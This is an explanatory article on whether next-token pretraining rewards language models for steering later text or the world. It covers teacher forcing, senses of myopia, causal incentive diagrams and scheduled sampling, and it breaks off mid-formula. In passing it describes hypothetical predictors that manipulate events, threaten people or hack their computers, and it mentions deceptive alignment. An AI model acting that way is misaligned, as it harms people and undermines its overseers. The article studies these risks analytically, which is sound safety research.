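# Myopic training incentives in next-token language models: why prediction objectives do not reward influencing the world

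## How next-token training works, and three things "myopic" can mean

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of their knowledge by practising this task, next-token prediction, on huge collections of existing writing. Developers call this first and largest phase of training pretraining. Since about 2019, researchers in AI safety have asked whether training a system to predict text also trains it to influence what happens, so that its predictions come out right. The usual answer is that it does not, because the predictions are scored against text that already exists, which the model's output cannot change. People often call this training "myopic", or short-sighted, but the word has at least three meanings in this debate, and pretraining is myopic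 in only one of them.

### Predicting text that already exists

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and at each step it assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Its imaginary model assigns "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08.

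The next word in the text is "all". Training scores the prediction with the logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Here that is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that put all its probability on the right word would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the right word approaches zero. The probabilities of other words affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for "all".

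A passage yields one such loss at every position. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds them up, while Jurafsky and Martin take the average; for passages of equal length the two differ only by a constant factor. For a passage of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, with T predictions to score, the average is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ),

where the sum runs over the positions t = 1 to T and the vertical bar means "given". Every w in this formula comes from the text. The model supplies only p.

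A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, using a method called gradient descent. For each parameter, a computer calculates how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes the step as θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where θ is the parameters, ∇loss is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. (In practice most developers use a refinement called Adam.) After one step on the example above, the model would give "all" slightly more than .44. The gradient does not push the model toward or away from changes that would leave the loss the same.

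Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of .33 as the next word after "So long and thanks for", but the true next word is "all". In the training procedure Jurafsky and Martin describe, called teacher forcing, the model always receives "all" before predicting the following word, whatever it predicted earlier. Its prediction is used only to compute the loss.

Generation works differently from training. A program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "the", everything afterwards depends on the words "So long and thanks for the", which nobody wrote. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, complain that people routinely conflate the two procedures. In their notation, the model in training gives a probability to the true token rᵢ based on a prompt and the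 true earlier tokens r₁ to rᵢ₋₁. In generation, the program draws a token r̂ᵢ based on the same prompt and the model's own earlier tokens r̂₁ to r̂ᵢ₋₁. The notation differs only in the hats, which mark the model's own tokens. A model can therefore affect its later inputs when it generates, but not when it trains on existing text.

The gap between the two procedures has drawn attention mostly as a source of errors. A model trained only to continue correct text may go wrong when it has to continue its own mistakes, which is known as exposure bias. Nagarajan and Bachmann argue that teacher forcing can also do harm earlier, during learning. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarises the mechanism using a case where the answer is a sequence of steps and the first step requires working out the whole plan. Teacher forcing gives the model the true earlier steps when it predicts each later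 one, so it can fill in the later steps without grasping the plan. The hard first step then gets too little gradient signal for the model to learn it. This problem concerns capability and has no direct bearing on safety, but it does show that supplying the true tokens affects what a model learns as well as making training convenient.

Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin list two more, instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict given text, but the text consists of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment commonly uses reinforcement learning, which can score a model on text it has produced itself. The discussion below is about pretraining unless it names another stage.

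### Columns, masks and attention

Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer, which can be pictured as a grid. Each input token has its own column, and each column is a stack of layers. The token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, each layer revises the list, and the top of the column outputs probabilities for the next token. A passage of a thousand tokens has a thousand columns, all with the same parameters and each making its own prediction.

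A column that used only its own token could not predict much. It is hard to predict what follows "for" without knowing that "So long and thanks" came before. Attention carries information between columns. At each layer, a column can use other columns' results from the layer below, weighting some more heavily than others. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) illustrate this with a sentence in which "it" refers to an animal. To compute the sixth layer for "it", the network relies heavily on the fifth-layer result for "animal".

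The whole passage is present during training, so the column for "for" could take the next word, "all", from the column to its right instead of predicting it. A causal mask prevents this by blocking attention to later columns, so information can move only upwards and from left to right. Having the true text from the start also makes training fast, because a computer can run every column and score every prediction in parallel.

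During training, later positions therefore receive both the true text and, through attention, the intermediate results inside the earlier columns. These intermediate results matter a good deal because training can adjust an earlier column's computation to suit the later columns that use it. The predictions at the top of each column are not passed to later positions.

### The fear of a predictor that steers

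The worry about influence is older than today's chatbots. Some researchers hoped to avoid the dangers of a powerful AI system acting in the world by building an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Even a forecaster, which looks like the mildest kind of oracle, can become more accurate in two ways, by understanding the world better or by making the world easier to forecast. For instance, a text predictor that can influence what comes next might bring about a repetitive passage, because repetition is easy to predict. Here, "steering" means choosing an output for its effect on later text or on the world instead of for its accuracy.

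The discussion developed on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety. The forum's topic page, *Myopia*, lists five posts by Abram Demski from the autumn of 2019. One of them, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", is a story about a prediction machine whose makers begin to wonder whether it will manipulate events. Myopia seemed like a way to prevent such manipulation, because a perfectly myopic agent, as the topic page defines it, would deal only with its current task and would not try to influence what comes later. It seemed that myopia could also help prevent deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims afterwards. A system that placed no value on anything later would have no reason to do this.

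Both hopes are about what a system pursues, while facts about pretraining, such as teacher forcing, are primarily about what training favours. The two can differ, so each needs its own term. A training incentive is a difference in loss or reward that makes training favour one behaviour over another. In the textbook example, raising the probability of "all" from .44 to .60 cuts the loss from 0.82 to 0.51, so there is an incentive to raise it. We can show this by arithmetic without deciding whether the model wants anything. A goal is something that the trained model itself works towards, both in situations that training covered and in those it didn't.

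In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines training a system to get as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. Coins collected after that cannot affect the gradient, so training puts no direct pressure on the system to care about them. The system could still end up with the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. Within the ten minutes, that goal may produce the same behaviour, and so the same reward, as the narrower one. Showing that training does not reward some behaviour therefore removes one reason to expect a model to aim at it, but other reasons can remain. For example, Carlsmith suggests that the broader goal might be simpler, and that gradient descent might favour simple solutions.

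### Three senses of "myopic"

The most helpful vocabulary here comes from *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus (2023). According to a note at the end, the ideas came from a human, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, wrote most of the text, with a human prompting it and selecting from its output. The human vouches for the result as technically correct. It is slightly unclear who that human was, because LessWrong lists janus as the only author, yet the acknowledgements thank janus for reviewing the post. None of this counts against the definitions, which anyone can check against the mechanics of training, but it is a reason to treat the post's looser remarks about how large models behave with more care.

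The first sense, cognitive myopia, means not thinking about the future at all. Pretraining does not favour this, because thinking about the future can help a model predict the next token. Suppose a model is predicting the next move in a record of a chess game. Good players choose moves by considering how the opponent will reply, so a model that works out the likely replies will predict the move better than one that does not. Training therefore favours working out those replies, even though the loss covers only a single token.

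The second sense is value myopia. A value-myopic predictor would give weight only to the accuracy of its next prediction. janus argues that next-token training does not produce this, even though each loss concerns one token, because training lowers the loss over the whole passage and attention lets later columns use what earlier ones computed. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower", the next word may well be "is", and predicting it does not require knowing where the tower stands. A model may still retrieve the location at that point because a later prediction will need it. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that training rewards only the prediction of a single token.

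The post claims that a model will sacrifice accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. Asked in the comments whether this would hold for a model of unlimited capacity, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld said that it would not, and that he did not take janus to be claiming so. The trade-off arises because a limited network must use some of the same computations for several predictions and cannot make them ideal for all. This reading seems right, since a model with enough capacity could prepare for later tokens without losing accuracy on the next one.

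The third sense, consequence-blindness, is the one that matters for steering. A consequence-blind model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects on the future. Training is consequence-blind if no score depends on what the model's outputs cause. Pretraining on human-written text qualifies, janus argues, because the text already exists and does not depend on anything the model does.

The second and third senses are easy to confuse because both concern later tokens. Oesterheld's comment under janus's post separates them with a toy model. Each data point consists of an input x followed by two items, z₁ and z₂. One component of the model processes x. A second component uses the result to predict z₁, and a third uses the same result together with the true z₁ to predict z₂. Whenever z₁ is 0, z₂ is also 0, but when z₁ is 1, z₂ depends on x in a complicated way. A predictor that steered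 would lean towards predicting 0 for z₁, to make its second task trivial. Training does not reward this, because the third component receives the true z₁ whatever the second one predicted. However, both losses shape the component that processes x, since both predictions use its output. If its capacity is small, it may improve the prediction of z₂ while making the prediction of z₁ somewhat worse. The toy model as a whole therefore lacks value myopia, although its training is still consequence-blind.

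| Sense of "myopic" | What a predictor with this property would do | Does pretraining have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia: not thinking about the future | Predict a chess move without considering the opponent's replies | No |
| Value myopia: giving no weight to later accuracy | At "The Eiffel Tower", compute only what helps to predict "is" | No |
| Consequence-blindness: ignoring what outputs bring about | Give "the" its accurate probability even if announcing another word would make the rest easier to predict | Yes, for text that the model has not influenced |

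LessWrong's topic page defines a myopic agent as one that attends only to the present task and does not try to influence later outcomes, which combines the second and third senses. Readers who merge these senses may wrongly infer that pretraining rewards steering because it rewards preparation for later tokens, or that models never work ahead because pretraining does not reward steering.

The third sense can also be tested, at least in simple settings. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, another post from 2023, proposes a game in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. A system that cooperates to get that later reward is acting on the consequences of its choice, so it is not consequence-blind.

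The qualification in the table's last row also comes from janus. Once the training data includes text that language models have written or influenced, the data is no longer fully independent of the model's own behaviour. The post does not settle what follows from this in theory or in practice.

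## Why the prediction loss gives no reward for steering later text

In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, janus suggested checking that pretraining on existing text is consequence-blind by listing the variables that training adjusts and asking which are causally upstream of the loss, meaning that changing them can change the loss. In a GPT-style model, the internal results at one token position can affect the loss on later predictions, because later positions can use them through attention. The probabilities output at that position affect only the loss term that scores their own accuracy.

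*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a 2019 forum post, had already made a similar argument. It responds to the fear that a powerful system trained to predict the contents of files might manipulate people, threaten them or hack its own computer to get files containing only zeros, which are easy to predict. The post argues that gradient descent works retrospectively. After a bad prediction, it changes the model in a way that would have made it more likely to predict that item correctly, and getting easier files later would not have helped with that item. The argument assumes that developers decide before training which data the system will see, which parts it must predict, and in what order.

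### The argument step by step

1. The text that the model has to predict exists before the model predicts it, and no prediction changes it.
2. Under teacher forcing, no prediction becomes part of the model's later input, because later columns receive the true tokens.
3. An output can therefore change the loss only through the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next.
4. Gradient descent changes the model only according to the slope of the loss, so no gradient favours an output for its effect on later text or on the world.

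Anyone with access to the training code can check that the text already exists and that predictions do not become inputs. The rest of the argument follows by deduction, which a single prediction can illustrate. In the textbook example, the model gave the true next word, "all", a probability of .44. A language model normally produces such probabilities by giving each token a score, which can be any number, and converting the scores with a function called the softmax. The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the true next token. The slopes are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that", so gradient descent raises the score of "all" and lowers the other three.

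These four numbers depend only on the model's probabilities and the actual next word, "all". They would be the same whether the passage went on with "the fish" or with a thousand random digits. Even if outputting "the" would have led to a perfectly predictable passage, the slope for "the" would still be 0.33, and training would still push its score down.

A prediction does have one lasting effect during training, because it helps determine the update to the parameters that make all later predictions. Perhaps for this reason, janus limits the claim to a single training step. Ordinary gradient descent does not reward this effect either, because it computes the slope of the loss on the current batch of text and does not account for how the update will change the loss on later batches.

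### The same argument as a causal graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for questions of this kind. It represents a system's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what directly affects what. One node is the system's decision, at least one is a utility that the system is supposed to maximise, and the rest are other facts. In the paper's main example, a recommender system decides which posts to show. The posts affect the user's opinions, the posts and opinions both affect what the user clicks on, and the clicks are the utility.

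Everitt and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has one on a variable X if its utility depends on how its decision influences X, apart from the decision's other effects. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to a utility. The recommender's graph contains such a path through the user's opinions. The system might therefore show posts that stir up strong emotions, for example because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the reward.

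The theorem covers situations with a single decision, which the paper treats as adequate for supervised learning, where a system learns from given right answers. For pretraining, the decision can be the choice of parameters, and the utility is the negative loss. Arrows lead from the parameters to the internal results in each column, then to the probabilities, and then to the loss. Arrows also lead from the true text to the columns, as input, and to the loss, as the right answers. No arrow leads from anything the model does to the true text. The graph therefore has no path from the parameters through the text to the loss, so it allows no incentive to control the text. It does have a path through the internal results, which agrees with janus's test.

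The graph also helps explain why the fear of steering seems natural. Everitt and colleagues distinguish control incentives from the value of control. A variable has value of control if the system would do better by being able to set it. Later text has value of control in pretraining, since an easier passage would mean a lower loss, but the model has no way to make the passage easier. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares variables that a system cannot influence with the strength of gravity, which people might like to reduce but cannot.

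The 2019 paper also describes a system that does have a causal path from its output, through the world, to its reward. People ask the system what a share will cost in a week, and its reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be right. Traders who read the answer will act on it, so the answer can change the price and therefore the reward. Similarly, a respected system that predicted a company's bankruptcy could cause it by frightening investors. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin for each question to decide whether people read the answer. If they read it, the system's reward is zero whatever happens. If nobody reads it, the reward depends on whether the answer was right. Pretraining has a similar separation without a coin, because nobody reads the predictions that are scored during training, and the text people read when they later use the model is normally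 not scored.

A missing path rules out the incentive for a model of any size and for any text, because the proof uses only the graph's arrows. However, Everitt and colleagues say that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that it cannot compare the strengths of different incentives. If a model's predictions do affect the data later used to score them, the graph above is wrong and its conclusion does not apply.

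### Why predicting each token and predicting the whole text agree

The argument that steering earns no reward on a single token also holds over a whole passage for a model of unlimited capacity trained on existing text with the logarithmic loss. The training loss adds up the losses at every position, but such a model cannot lower the total by predicting one token worse in order to predict the next ten better.

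Consider one position. Let p(w) be the true probability that the next token is w, given everything before it, and let q(w) be the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w), measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that −KL(p‖q) ≤ Σ p(w)[q(w)/p(w) − 1], and this sum is at most zero because the probabilities in q add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same, so at any single position, a model gets the lowest expected loss by predicting the true probabilities.

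For a whole passage, the probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, writes out the case of two tokens. If P is the distribution of the data and Q is the model's distribution, the extra loss is

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P₁‖Q₁) + E[KL(P₂|z ‖ Q₂|z)], with z drawn from P₁.

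The first term compares the true and predicted probabilities of the first token. The second compares them for the second token, given that the first was z, and averages over values of z drawn from the data distribution P₁. Q₁ does not appear in the second term, so changing the first prediction cannot lower it. If z were drawn from Q₁ instead, the model could lower the second term by giving more probability to first tokens whose continuations are easy to predict.

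A model with unlimited capacity can therefore bring both terms to zero separately, and the same reasoning extends to any number of tokens. The total loss is lowest only when the model gives the true conditional probability at every position, in every context that occurs in the data. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the true probability of each whole passage, so with unlimited capacity, predicting each token and predicting the whole text have the same optimum.

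A model of limited capacity may still trade accuracy at one position for accuracy at another, but this does not reward it for changing the text, since each term in the loss measures only how well the model predicts a token that is already there. The proof also does not cover contexts that never occur in the data. A model could assign any probabilities after such a context without changing its training loss, and this matters when it generates its own text.

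### A hard continuation and an easy one

Whether the loss rewards steering depends on where the continuation comes from, as a small example shows. Suppose every text in the training data begins with the letter A or the letter B, with A appearing 60% of the time. After A, the next token is equally likely to be any of eight options, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 3 bits on it. (A bit is the loss from giving the correct token a probability of one half.) After B, the next token is always the same, so a perfect predictor has no loss on it. A predictor that could choose its text would therefore minimize its loss by choosing B.

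Let q be the probability that the model gives to A at the start, and suppose that it predicts the second token as well as possible. Under teacher forcing, the expected loss in bits is

−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q) + 0.6 × 3.

The last term is 1.8 for every q, because the hard continuation follows whenever A appears in the data. Setting the slope to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so the best value is q = 0.6, the true frequency.

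Now change the rule so that the continuation follows a letter drawn from the model's own probabilities. The data still score the first prediction, but the hard continuation now appears with probability q, and the expected loss becomes

−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q) + 3q.

The last term falls as q falls, so the total loss is lowest when the model produces A less often than A appears in the data. Setting the slope to zero gives a quadratic equation whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.23.

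| Probability given to A | Loss on the first letter | Total loss if the continuation follows the true letter | Total loss if it follows the model's own letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 2.77 bits | 2.77 bits |
| 0.23 | 1.42 bits | 3.22 bits | 2.11 bits |

Moving from 0.60 to 0.23 raises the loss on the first token by 0.45 bits in both cases. When the continuation follows the model's own letter, the move also lowers the loss on the second token by 1.11 bits, so steering reduces the total loss. Under teacher forcing, the move does not lower the loss on the second token, so steering increases the total loss.

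### What training does to a predictor that steers anyway

*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* considers whether a model might come to steer by accident. It argues that further steps of gradient descent would be just as likely to discard the strategy at random, because nothing in training preserves it. This seems right when steering doesn't affect the model's predictions on the training data. When it does, training works against it. A model that gave A a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.6 would incur an extra 0.45 bits of loss per text, and gradient descent would push the probability back up.

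The same writer soon became less sure, and argued in a follow-up post, *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, that steering could arise as a side effect of habits that training rewards. For example, noticing that a commercial break is starting helps a system predict the next frame of a television broadcast, but it is also a prediction about the next few minutes. Suppose a system that predicts in this way assigns a high probability to an output X and a low probability to a later event Y, then infers that X would cause Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, it has chosen an output partly for its effects. People often make this kind of mistake, and the writer sees no way to guarantee that a machine never would.

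A commenter replied that gradient descent corrects a model only towards the text in its training data. If the model predicts that the EU will pass laws about potatoes and the text has "corn" instead, the update makes "corn" more likely. The words "Help I'm stuck in a GPU Factory" might lead to easier inputs later, but they are a poor prediction of the next words in an ordinary document, so training discourages them.

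The reply is right that gradient descent does not in itself reward a model for modelling its own effects, and the post's writer had already agreed. They disagree about errors. If a model mistakenly lowers its estimate of X while predicting existing text, its loss rises and training tends to remove the mistake. Training cannot do the same in situations it never tests, so the argument about loss does not establish what goals or habits a model might show there.

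### Feeding the model its own words

Some training methods meet only one of the argument's two conditions. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes a method intended to reduce exposure bias, the trouble models have in continuing text that contains their own mistakes. At each position in training, the model receives at random either the true previous word or one it generated itself, with the true word becoming less common as training goes on. On an image-captioning test, this raised the score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 89.5 to 92.1. Using only the model's own words from the start lowered the score to 49.7.

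The model's output can now affect its later inputs, but the right answers do not change. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the objective differs from teacher forcing only in the words on which the model bases its predictions. In the example with A and B, suppose the program always shows the model its own letter. The second token still follows the true letter, and the model's own letter carries no information about the true one. If the token that follows B is not one of the eight that can follow A, the best possible loss on the second token is 2.77 bits whichever letter the program draws. Drawing B more often does not reduce this loss, so the best value of q is still 0.6.

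Huszár shows that when this version of the method always supplies the model's own words, the loss is lowest for a model that ignores the preceding words and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency at that position. The model then learns the wrong distribution of text, but it does not learn to steer the text.

The case is less clear-cut when the inputs mix true words with the model's own. In the A and B example, the column that predicts the second token receives a letter without any marker of whether it came from the data or the model. If the model rarely produces B, a B in the input is more likely to come from the data and so is more informative. If a fair coin decided the source of the letter, and the gradient counted this effect, the best q would move from 0.60 to about 0.61. This tiny shift favours A, the letter with the harder continuation. Feeding predictions back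 can therefore create a small incentive to choose an output for its effect on later inputs, but no incentive to make the text easier to predict, because the text itself does not change.

The original method does not reward even this small shift. Bengio and colleagues noted that the gradient of later losses could pass back through the choice of word, but left this for future work, so each update treats the chosen word as given. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, considered this a defect. In their example, the right translation is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling responds to the last word by making "purrs" more likely after "dog". Goyal and colleagues wanted the error at "barks" to also count against the earlier choice of "dog".

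Choosing the most probable word is an all-or-nothing step, so it gives gradient descent no useful slope. Goyal and colleagues therefore replaced the chosen word with a smooth blend of words, dominated by the most probable one, through which the gradient can pass. On a German-to-English translation test, their best version scored 20.60 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 19.11 for ordinary training. Their method lets training favour an output partly for its effect on later losses. They note that the model's own previous word depends on its parameters, unlike the true previous word, which is the only one teacher forcing uses.

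### Predicting a character who seeks power

Human writing is full of people who plan, deceive and compete for power, and a good predictor has to predict them. Suppose a model is predicting the text of a novel in which a courtier who wants the throne has just learned the chancellor's secret. If courtiers in such novels use blackmail 70% of the time, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving blackmail a probability of 0.7. It may need to work out what the courtier wants and how she would get it, and its output may then look as if it came from something that wants power.

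Suppose a model is trained on a novel in which a woman plots to take power from a king. The loss rewards the model for predicting the text accurately, whether or not she succeeds. If most plots in such novels fail, the best prediction is that hers will probably fail too, and a model that put too much probability on her success would have a higher average loss. janus says of consequence-blind predictors in general that the actions they predict are aimed at gaining power for the simulated character, not for the predictor. If the next chapter follows the king's loyal guard, the same training rewards accurate prediction of the guard's attempts to stop her.

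The model's output can still cause harm. A program could connect the model to an email account and send the courtier's threats to a real person. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of a control incentive, so a system can have large effects on something it has no incentive to control. Consequence-blind training also doesn't protect against people who use the model to predict what a power-seeker would do and then act on the prediction.

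### Why training does not correct repetitive loops

Language models sometimes repeat the same sentence over and over when they generate long passages. These loops can arise without any reward for producing easily predicted text, partly because of how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. They can look like evidence of steering because a repeated sentence is very easy to predict.

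Suppose a model has learned the true probabilities in the A and B example. A program that always takes the most probable next token will start with A. A program that searches for the most probable whole text will start with B, because B and its only continuation have a joint probability of 0.4, while A followed by any one of its eight options has a probability of 0.075. The second program appears biased towards the predictable branch, although nothing in training favoured it. A program that samples tokens from the model's probabilities will produce A 60% of the time, as the data do. A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* cited research on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which searching for the most likely text gave degenerate results and random sampling reduced the problem.

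Small errors in the model's probabilities can also prolong a loop. Suppose that after a sentence has appeared several times in a row, real texts repeat it again 90% of the time, but the model assigns a 95% probability to another repeat. This error adds only about 0.03 bits to the expected loss each time. If both probabilities stay the same, real texts will repeat the sentence 9 more times on average, while the model will repeat it 19 more times. Because training supplies the true text at every step, the loss includes the 0.03 bits but not the effect of the ten extra sentences the model would generate.

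As janus points out, pretraining gives a model no direct incentive to avoid such loops, for the same reason that it gives no incentive to steer. No loss depends on what follows from the model's own words. Training would encourage loops if it rewarded outputs for making later text easy to predict, and discourage them if it rewarded outputs for leading to natural text.

Developers who want fewer loops therefore have to add something to the standard method. They can change how the program chooses words, but according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), random sampling does not solve the underlying problem with the training objective. The survey also describes unlikelihood training, which keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty for giving high probability to unwanted tokens, such as repeated ones. We would expect developers to need these remedies if the prediction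 loss ignored the consequences of outputs, but this is only modest evidence, because a model with poor probabilities might also loop under a loss that accounted for consequences.

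## How attention rewards work done for later predictions

Pretraining rewards early computation that helps predict a later token, but it does not reward a model for making later text easier to predict. In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose the passage continues "is a famous landmark in the city of Paris". The column over "Tower" may retrieve the location before the column over "of" uses it to predict "Paris". Training can strengthen this early retrieval because the gradient of the loss on "Paris" flows back through attention to the computation over "Tower".

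### How a later loss changes an earlier column

Let hᵢ be the list of numbers in column i at some layer. The next layer multiplies hᵢ by learned weights to produce two further lists, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A later column j produces a query qⱼ from its own numbers. The product qⱼ·kᵢ measures how well the query matches each key, and a softmax turns these matches into attention weights aⱼᵢ that add up to 1. Column j then receives the weighted sum

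oⱼ = Σ aⱼᵢ vᵢ, taken over the positions i ≤ j.

The key affects how much weight later columns give to column i, and the value is what they receive from it. Gradient descent works through the same computation in reverse:

1. It starts from ℓⱼ, the loss on the token that follows position j, and calculates the slope of that loss with respect to oⱼ. Call this slope g.
2. The slope with respect to the value vᵢ is aⱼᵢ g, because vᵢ contributes to oⱼ in proportion to its weight.
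3. The slope with respect to the match between query and key is aⱼᵢ g·(vᵢ − oⱼ), which is negative when giving more weight to column i would lower the loss.
4. Both slopes pass back through the key and the value to hᵢ, and from there to every parameter that helped to compute hᵢ.

For simplicity, suppose each value is a single number, the column over "of" gives "Tower" a weight of 0.6, and g is −2. The slope for the "Tower" value is then −1.2, so raising that value by 0.1 would lower the loss on "Paris" by about 0.12. If the value is 1 and the weighted sum is 0.7, the slope for the match is 0.6 × (−2) × 0.3 = −0.36, so training also favours a closer match. If the weight were zero, both slopes would be zero, and the loss on "Paris" would not affect the "Tower" column by this route.

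Information can also take indirect paths. The column over "landmark" might use the result from "Tower" and pass something on to the column over "of". The full gradient adds up the contributions of all such paths.

### The double sum over positions

A transformer uses the same parameters in every column, which makes it hard to see which part of an update serves which prediction. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the parts by imagining that each column i has its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ. Because information moves only from left to right, the loss at position j depends on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ and on no others. Setting all the copies equal again gives the ordinary gradient as a double sum:

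∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, where i runs from 1 to n and j runs from i to n.

Each term gives the effect on the loss at position j of changing the parameters at position i alone. For a passage with three predictions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters at position 1 | Own prediction | Later prediction | Later prediction |
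| Parameters at position 2 | No effect | Own prediction | Later prediction |
| Parameters at position 3 | No effect | No effect | Own prediction |

The entries marked "own prediction" are the diagonal terms, where i = j, and those marked "later prediction" are the off-diagonal terms, where i < j. The off-diagonal terms reward the "Tower" column for retrieving a location that only a later column needs.

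A passage with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but the individual terms can be small. Wu and colleagues measured both groups in Pythia-410M, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. At every stage they measured, the diagonal terms together gave a larger gradient than the off-diagonal terms. The immediate prediction therefore influenced that model's training more than later predictions did, although later predictions contributed throughout.

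### Why the off-diagonal terms do not reward steering

Column i affects later losses only through the keys and values that later columns read. The network computes these from the numbers inside the column, before the final step that turns the top of the column into probabilities, so that final step affects only the column's own loss. For this reason, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) left out the final step's parameters when they compared the gradients from present and future losses in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*.

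A change inside the "Tower" column can still alter both its output and what later columns receive. Suppose that retrieving the location lowers the probability of "is" from .80 to .75, because the column has less capacity to predict the next word. This raises the loss on "is" by about 0.06. If the retrieved location lowers the loss on "Paris" by 0.20, training favours the change. The next word in the passage is still "is", however, and its lower probability did not help predict "Paris". If the column could retrieve the location and keep "is" at .80, the total loss would be lower still.

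Wu and colleagues describe larger models as "planning for the future", and in their experiments this means preparing information inside the network.

### When accuracy now costs accuracy later

In Oesterheld's toy model, a shared encoder processes an input x, one head predicts z₁, and another predicts z₂. Suppose x consists of two fair coin tosses, a and b, where z₁ matches a 75% of the time and z₂ always matches b. The trade-off arises if the encoder has room for only one toss, because it can then help only one of the two predictions.

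| What the encoder passes on | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0.81 bits | 1.00 bit | 1.81 bits |
| b only | 1.00 bit | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Both, if there is room | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

If the encoder can pass on only one toss, training on both losses favours passing on b, which raises the first loss by 0.19 bits but lowers the second by a full bit. If it can pass on both tosses, there is no trade-off, which is consistent with the earlier result that a model of unlimited capacity can predict every token as well as possible at the same time.

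When the encoder passes on only b, the first head has no information about z₁, so it gives the two values of z₁ equal probability, which is the best prediction it can make. The trade-off does not bias the first head toward whichever answer would help the second.

This depends on teacher forcing. Oesterheld points out that if the second head received the first head's prediction instead of the true z₁, training could push the encoder to distort that prediction in ways that helped the second head. Blocking the gradient along that path would remove this pressure, so training would still adjust the first head only for its own accuracy.

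### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Off-diagonal terms exist in any ordinarily trained transformer, but this does not tell us how much they change what the model computes. Later columns could also benefit from information that earlier columns needed for their own predictions. For example, predicting the word after "The old sailor" requires identifying the subject as a singular noun, and a later column may need the same information to choose between "was" and "were".

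Wu and colleagues call this kind of information breadcrumbs. The column computes it for its present prediction, and it happens to help later ones too. In pre-caching, a column computes information because it will help later predictions, even though it is useless for the present one. Passing on b in the toy model is pre-caching, since b is irrelevant to z₁.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues consider models in which each column serves only its own prediction. They call parameters θ̃ myopic if, with all earlier columns fixed at θ̃, no other choice for the present column would give a lower loss on the present token, added up over positions:

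θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ.

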